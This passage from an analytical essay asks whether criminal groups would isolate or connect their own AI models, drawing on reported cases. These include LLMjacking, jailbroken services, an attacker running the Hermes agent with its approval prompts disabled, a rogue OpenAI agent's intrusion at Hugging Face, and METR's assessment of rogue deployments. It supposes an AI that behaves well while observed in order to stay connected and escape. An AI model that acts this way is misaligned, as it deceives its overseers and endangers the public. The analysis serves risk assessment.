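Fewer connections also mean fewer chances for a mistake. If each connection independently had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the AI could exploit, a laboratory with 50 connections would have a 92% chance of at least one such flaw, and a group with two connections would have about a 10% chance. But OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service they examined. Not all of those flaws would have let a model escape, but if the chance were anywhere near 90% per connection, even one connection would be too risky. The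 group's small size therefore makes a full air gap easy to maintain, but does little to make a partial connection safe.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a new model, they can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. A criminal group that connects its AI to the internet to make money reaches the same stage, but it never learned to align the AI and probably has nobody monitoring it.

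## What do criminal groups choose in practice, and who bears the risk?

Criminals today rarely have to choose between isolating an AI and using it. They rent, download or steal access to a model and connect it to the internet from the start. These habits are indirect evidence of what a group with a self-trained AI would do, because an attacker who connects a model that millions of other people have used takes little personal risk.

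### Where attackers get their AI

| Source | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rented account | Strongest public models, no hardware needed | The provider can watch requests and close the account |
| Stolen or resold access | The same models for less money | Access may stop at any moment |
| Underground "unfiltered" service | Doesn't refuse criminal requests | Weaker models, and still a subscription to pay |
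| Downloaded model | No provider watching | Takes skill and computing power to run |

According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which need more expertise and computing power. That may have changed since, because attackers using ARTEX have mostly chosen Chinese models. Open models are also becoming easier to run. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as increasingly usable on low-cost hardware.

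The unfiltered services, such as WormGPT, are mostly adapted open models or jailbroken commercial models, which have been tricked into ignoring their safety rules. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* rates these services as good enough for phishing emails and simple malware, but well below the best commercial models at long, multi-step attacks.

Google's researchers called the price of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reported in September. Many attackers steal access instead. In LLMjacking, a criminal runs a language model on someone else's account or cloud computers, and the owner gets the bill. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found early sellers offering such access to people AI companies had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries.

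The trade has since become more specialised. Some groups break into companies' accounts, while others, which Google calls LLM Mixers, pool the stolen access and resell it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Some sellers offer discounts of up to 97% and promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. Even so, @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* (2026) reports that the average price of AI accounts on the underground forums Google watches more than doubled during 2026, as the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply.

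The Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the 1.4 billion tokens that agents read in one ARTEX intrusion would cost from $140 to $35,000. Some victims of the theft incurred over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

Training an AI takes computing power too, and a group that has to steal it can't air-gap the result, because the machines are in a victim's data centre and the thieves can only reach them over the internet. An air gap requires owning the hardware, so only groups that have some money, or that can train a powerful AI on very cheap machines, can choose between isolation and use.

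### Running a model where the provider can't see it

Some attackers do run models themselves. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked spying group, installed an open model inside cloud systems it had broken into. According to Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, this let the group use computing power it didn't own and avoid some of the monitoring that comes with a commercial AI service. SiliconANGLE likewise reports that AI providers couldn't see the group's prompts. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

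People often call a model like this "local", which here meant only that its prompts stayed inside the victim's cloud. The computers were online, and the spies controlled them from elsewhere. The setup protected the attackers from the AI company. Its reported benefits did not include protecting the outside world from the AI, which is what an air gap does.

### The attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance

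An operation against Thailand's Ministry of Finance shows how little supervision some attackers give an AI agent. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, the security company Hunt.io found three folders that the attackers had left publicly accessible on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes the 585 files inside, which included stolen passwords, attack programs and the agent's own records. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* notes that the intrusion was still in progress.

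The agent was Hermes, a free program released in February. Hermes normally asks a person to approve any potentially dangerous command, but the operator had switched on "YOLO" mode, which removes these requests. The agent then explored the ministry's machines, looked for ways to gain more control over them and searched a web folder that held staff records going back to 2012. At one point it produced output faster than the server could process it.

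Hunt.io could not tell how the attackers first got in and found no evidence that they had copied the staff records. It recovered many scripts that a person might have run by hand, and the operator chose the ministry and told the agent which folder to list.

Approving commands takes an attacker a few seconds each, far less effort than an air gap would, and this operator wouldn't do even that. But the safeguard mainly protected other people, because if Hermes had damaged something, it would most likely have been the ministry's computers. The case is therefore better evidence of how attackers treat their victims than of whether they would isolate an AI that threatened the attackers themselves.

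### Caution could keep the AI offline

A group that trained its own AI would have more to lose, because the AI would be expensive and might act against the group. The group could still earn money while keeping the AI offline, by using it to find software flaws, write exploits and sort stolen files. The division of labour in LLMjacking suggests that the underground economy can support a supplier that never attacks anyone directly.

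The best argument that criminals would keep their AI offline is that other criminals might steal it. Thieves already target AI models and research. One extortion group took a healthcare company's drug research and proprietary model and threatened to publish both, according to SiliconANGLE, and UNC6508 has gone after AI research. A gang that connected its AI to the internet would expose its most valuable possession to the people best able to steal it. Gangs understand theft by rivals much better than they understand alignment, so fear of theft seems a more reliable motive for caution than fear of misaligned AI.

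Fear of theft, though, only gives criminals a reason to protect the weights. Limiting the AI's connection to a narrow text link would do that and still let the AI attack.

### Competition could connect it

A cautious group also has to compete with reckless ones. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. An offline AI can't carry out such attacks. Hultquist also says that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale than before, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. If so, speed earns criminals more than finding new flaws, which is what an offline AI does best.

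Competition can lead to most of the trade running on connected AI even if most groups are careful. Suppose ten groups start at the same size. One connects its AI to the internet and doubles its business every year, while the other nine stay the same size. After four years, the connected group does 16 units of business and the others do nine in total, so nearly two-thirds of the trade runs on connected AI even though no other group has connected its own. Members of the careful groups would also see the connected group getting rich, and one of them could leave with a copy of their group's model weights on a memory stick.

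Experience would also encourage groups to connect their AI. If a group connects its AI for an evening and nothing goes wrong, its members will probably take that as a sign that the AI is safe. But an AI that wanted to stay connected would have reason to behave well that evening.

This argument holds only if growth continues. A gang that attacks more victims attracts more attention from police. Some profitable crimes, such as romance-baiting, also work almost as well when a person slowly relays messages between the AI and the internet. Competition is therefore likely to lead hackers to connect their AIs sooner than fraudsters do.

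### Early systems could be too weak for the choice to matter

Even if a group's AI is disloyal, it might do little harm once connected to the internet because it isn't capable enough. The strongest support for this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

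METR's reasoning applies unusually well to criminals because it attributes the safety of Anthropic's models to their limited ability rather than to good monitoring. Limited ability would protect a gang that does no monitoring just as much, and a small group's first AI would probably be weaker than Anthropic's.

An earlier METR assessment covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without its owner's permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. A gang might be slower than those companies to notice a rogue deployment, so even one that is easy to shut down could last longer.

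METR assessed the models that existed in July, and companies have released stronger ones since. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Even if the risk of catastrophe is low, connected models can still do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed.

This argument also works less well for a group that trains its own AI. Criminals can already rent or download models that break into companies, so a self-trained AI is only worth the trouble if it does something those models can't or won't do. An AI that was only as good as a rented model but never refused a request might be useful and still too weak to escape, so connecting it to the internet might do no lasting damage for a while. The group would then come to see running its AI online as sensible, and would probably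 do the same with a stronger version that might be able to escape.

A connected AI seems the most likely of the three outcomes for groups that make their money from hacking, though the first such AIs may well be too weak to escape. Some careful groups will probably stay offline, but that protects other people only if nearly every group does the same. If 100 groups each independently had a 95% chance of staying offline, the chance that all 100 did would be 0.6%. Byrnes imagines tens of thousands of actors able to train a superintelligence.

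### Who pays if the AI escapes

A criminal group that connects a dangerous AI to the internet takes all the profit, but if the AI escapes, the harm could fall on anyone with a computer, or on everyone. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river.

Suppose connecting the AI to the internet would earn a group an extra $2 million but create a 1% chance that the AI escapes. The members value what they would lose in an escape, including their freedom and lives, at $50 million. An escape would do $10 billion of harm to everyone else.

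| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra profit for the group | $2 million |
| Expected loss to the group (1% of $50 million) | $500,000 |
| Expected loss to everyone else (1% of $10 billion) | $100 million |

A selfish group would connect the AI to the internet, even if it were well informed and rational, because it expects a profit of $1.5 million. The expected harm to others is 50 times that profit, most of which is stolen. If an escape endangered all of humanity, a gang of ten would make up only about one 800-millionth of the people at risk.

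The risk is also uneven within a group. Trafficked workers who carried the AI's messages would be the most exposed, yet they get none of the profit and have no say.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows on a small scale how the burden falls on outsiders. OpenAI was running the test, but Hugging Face had to work out what had happened. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading American models declined to help analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and later helped Hugging Face strengthen its defences, whereas an anonymous gang would have disappeared.

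An AI can also harm people by mistake in ways that earn its owner nothing. In a ransomware attack, criminals scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them. A lone hacker used AI agents for most of one such attack, which the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. Walton told Axios that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, so the hacker might have lost a payment. Walton also said that the agent had scrambled the data in a way that nobody could reverse, so the victim lost the files.

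### Groups that don't care whether they survive

An air gap appeals to criminals because they want to stay alive and free to spend the money. A group that doesn't care about its own survival can leave the $50 million in the example out of its calculation, so any profit would justify connecting the AI to the internet.

Such a group might still want to control the AI. Members who would die for a political cause presumably don't want an AI to take over their campaign and redirect it. They would have a reason to test the AI offline, and perhaps to keep it there until they were ready to act. But they would tolerate a much higher chance of failure than criminals who hope to retire on what they make.

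A group that wants destruction for its own sake would be more dangerous, because it might count the AI's escape as a success. It wouldn't have to choose between safety and use, since it never wanted safety. Threats of prison or death wouldn't deter it, and a warning that the AI could kill everyone might encourage it. Its only reason to keep the AI offline would be to avoid discovery while preparing.

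The attackers in the cases above wanted money or information, which are of little use to someone who expects to die. Groups that want mass destruction are probably rare, and they would still have to train the AI. If training became cheap, though, even a few such groups would matter, because one escaped AI might be enough to cause that destruction.

### What connecting exposes

An air-gapped AI sends no traffic for anyone to detect. Police might still learn about it from an informant or from the purchase of unusual hardware. Victims would see the exploits and messages it produced, but probably nothing that revealed where the AI was or even that the group had one.

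Connecting an AI to the internet creates evidence. If the AI is rented, some of that evidence goes straight to the provider. Anthropic, for example, scores suspicious accounts partly on the skill and intent shown in their prompts and tool use. A group with a self-trained AI avoids this kind of monitoring whether or not the AI is online, so defenders must rely on evidence from victims' networks and the group's own servers.

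Defenders can currently see quite a lot, because the tools attackers use "trade stealth for velocity", as Google put it. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The FBI has also published signs that organisations can use to recognise it, ETV Bharat reported.

The attackers' servers can reveal more. In the Thai case, Hunt.io used features of the server's security certificates to find two more machines, and a settings file recorded the address from which the operator had logged in. Trend Micro found a badly protected server that exposed another group's conversations with its AI agent. Those conversations described how the group had broken into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The FBI plans to use AI to map attackers' servers and help identify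 who is behind them, according to CyberScoop.

Criminals may have a stronger reason to stay offline because of the risk of arrest than because of the risk of losing control of an AI. The risk of arrest didn't keep the attackers in these cases offline, and they left their files open for anyone to read.

Researchers are more likely to find careless attackers, however, and a careful group may leave far fewer traces. UNC6508 stayed inside some research networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. Attackers also send traffic through computers they have already taken over, so the trail may lead to another victim. The password thieves in Mandiant's six-hour case worked from a victim's cloud systems, so their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate company.

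Known tools are also easier to recognise than new ones. Hunt.io's search for the Hermes control page returned about 5,900 records in a month, but Hermes is popular with ordinary users, so many of those pages probably belong to innocent people. A self-trained AI running on software the group wrote itself would match no published description until someone had caught it. Google expects attackers to become stealthier, and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report.

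Even good evidence may come too late. The attackers had already compromised several of the Thai ministry's systems when Hunt.io found their server. Thailand's cyber authorities received the warning on 15 July, six days after the first folder was captured. That delay is tolerable when the worst outcome is stolen files. But if a self-trained AI had used those six days to copy itself to other computers, the police might be unable to switch it off even after arresting everyone who built it.
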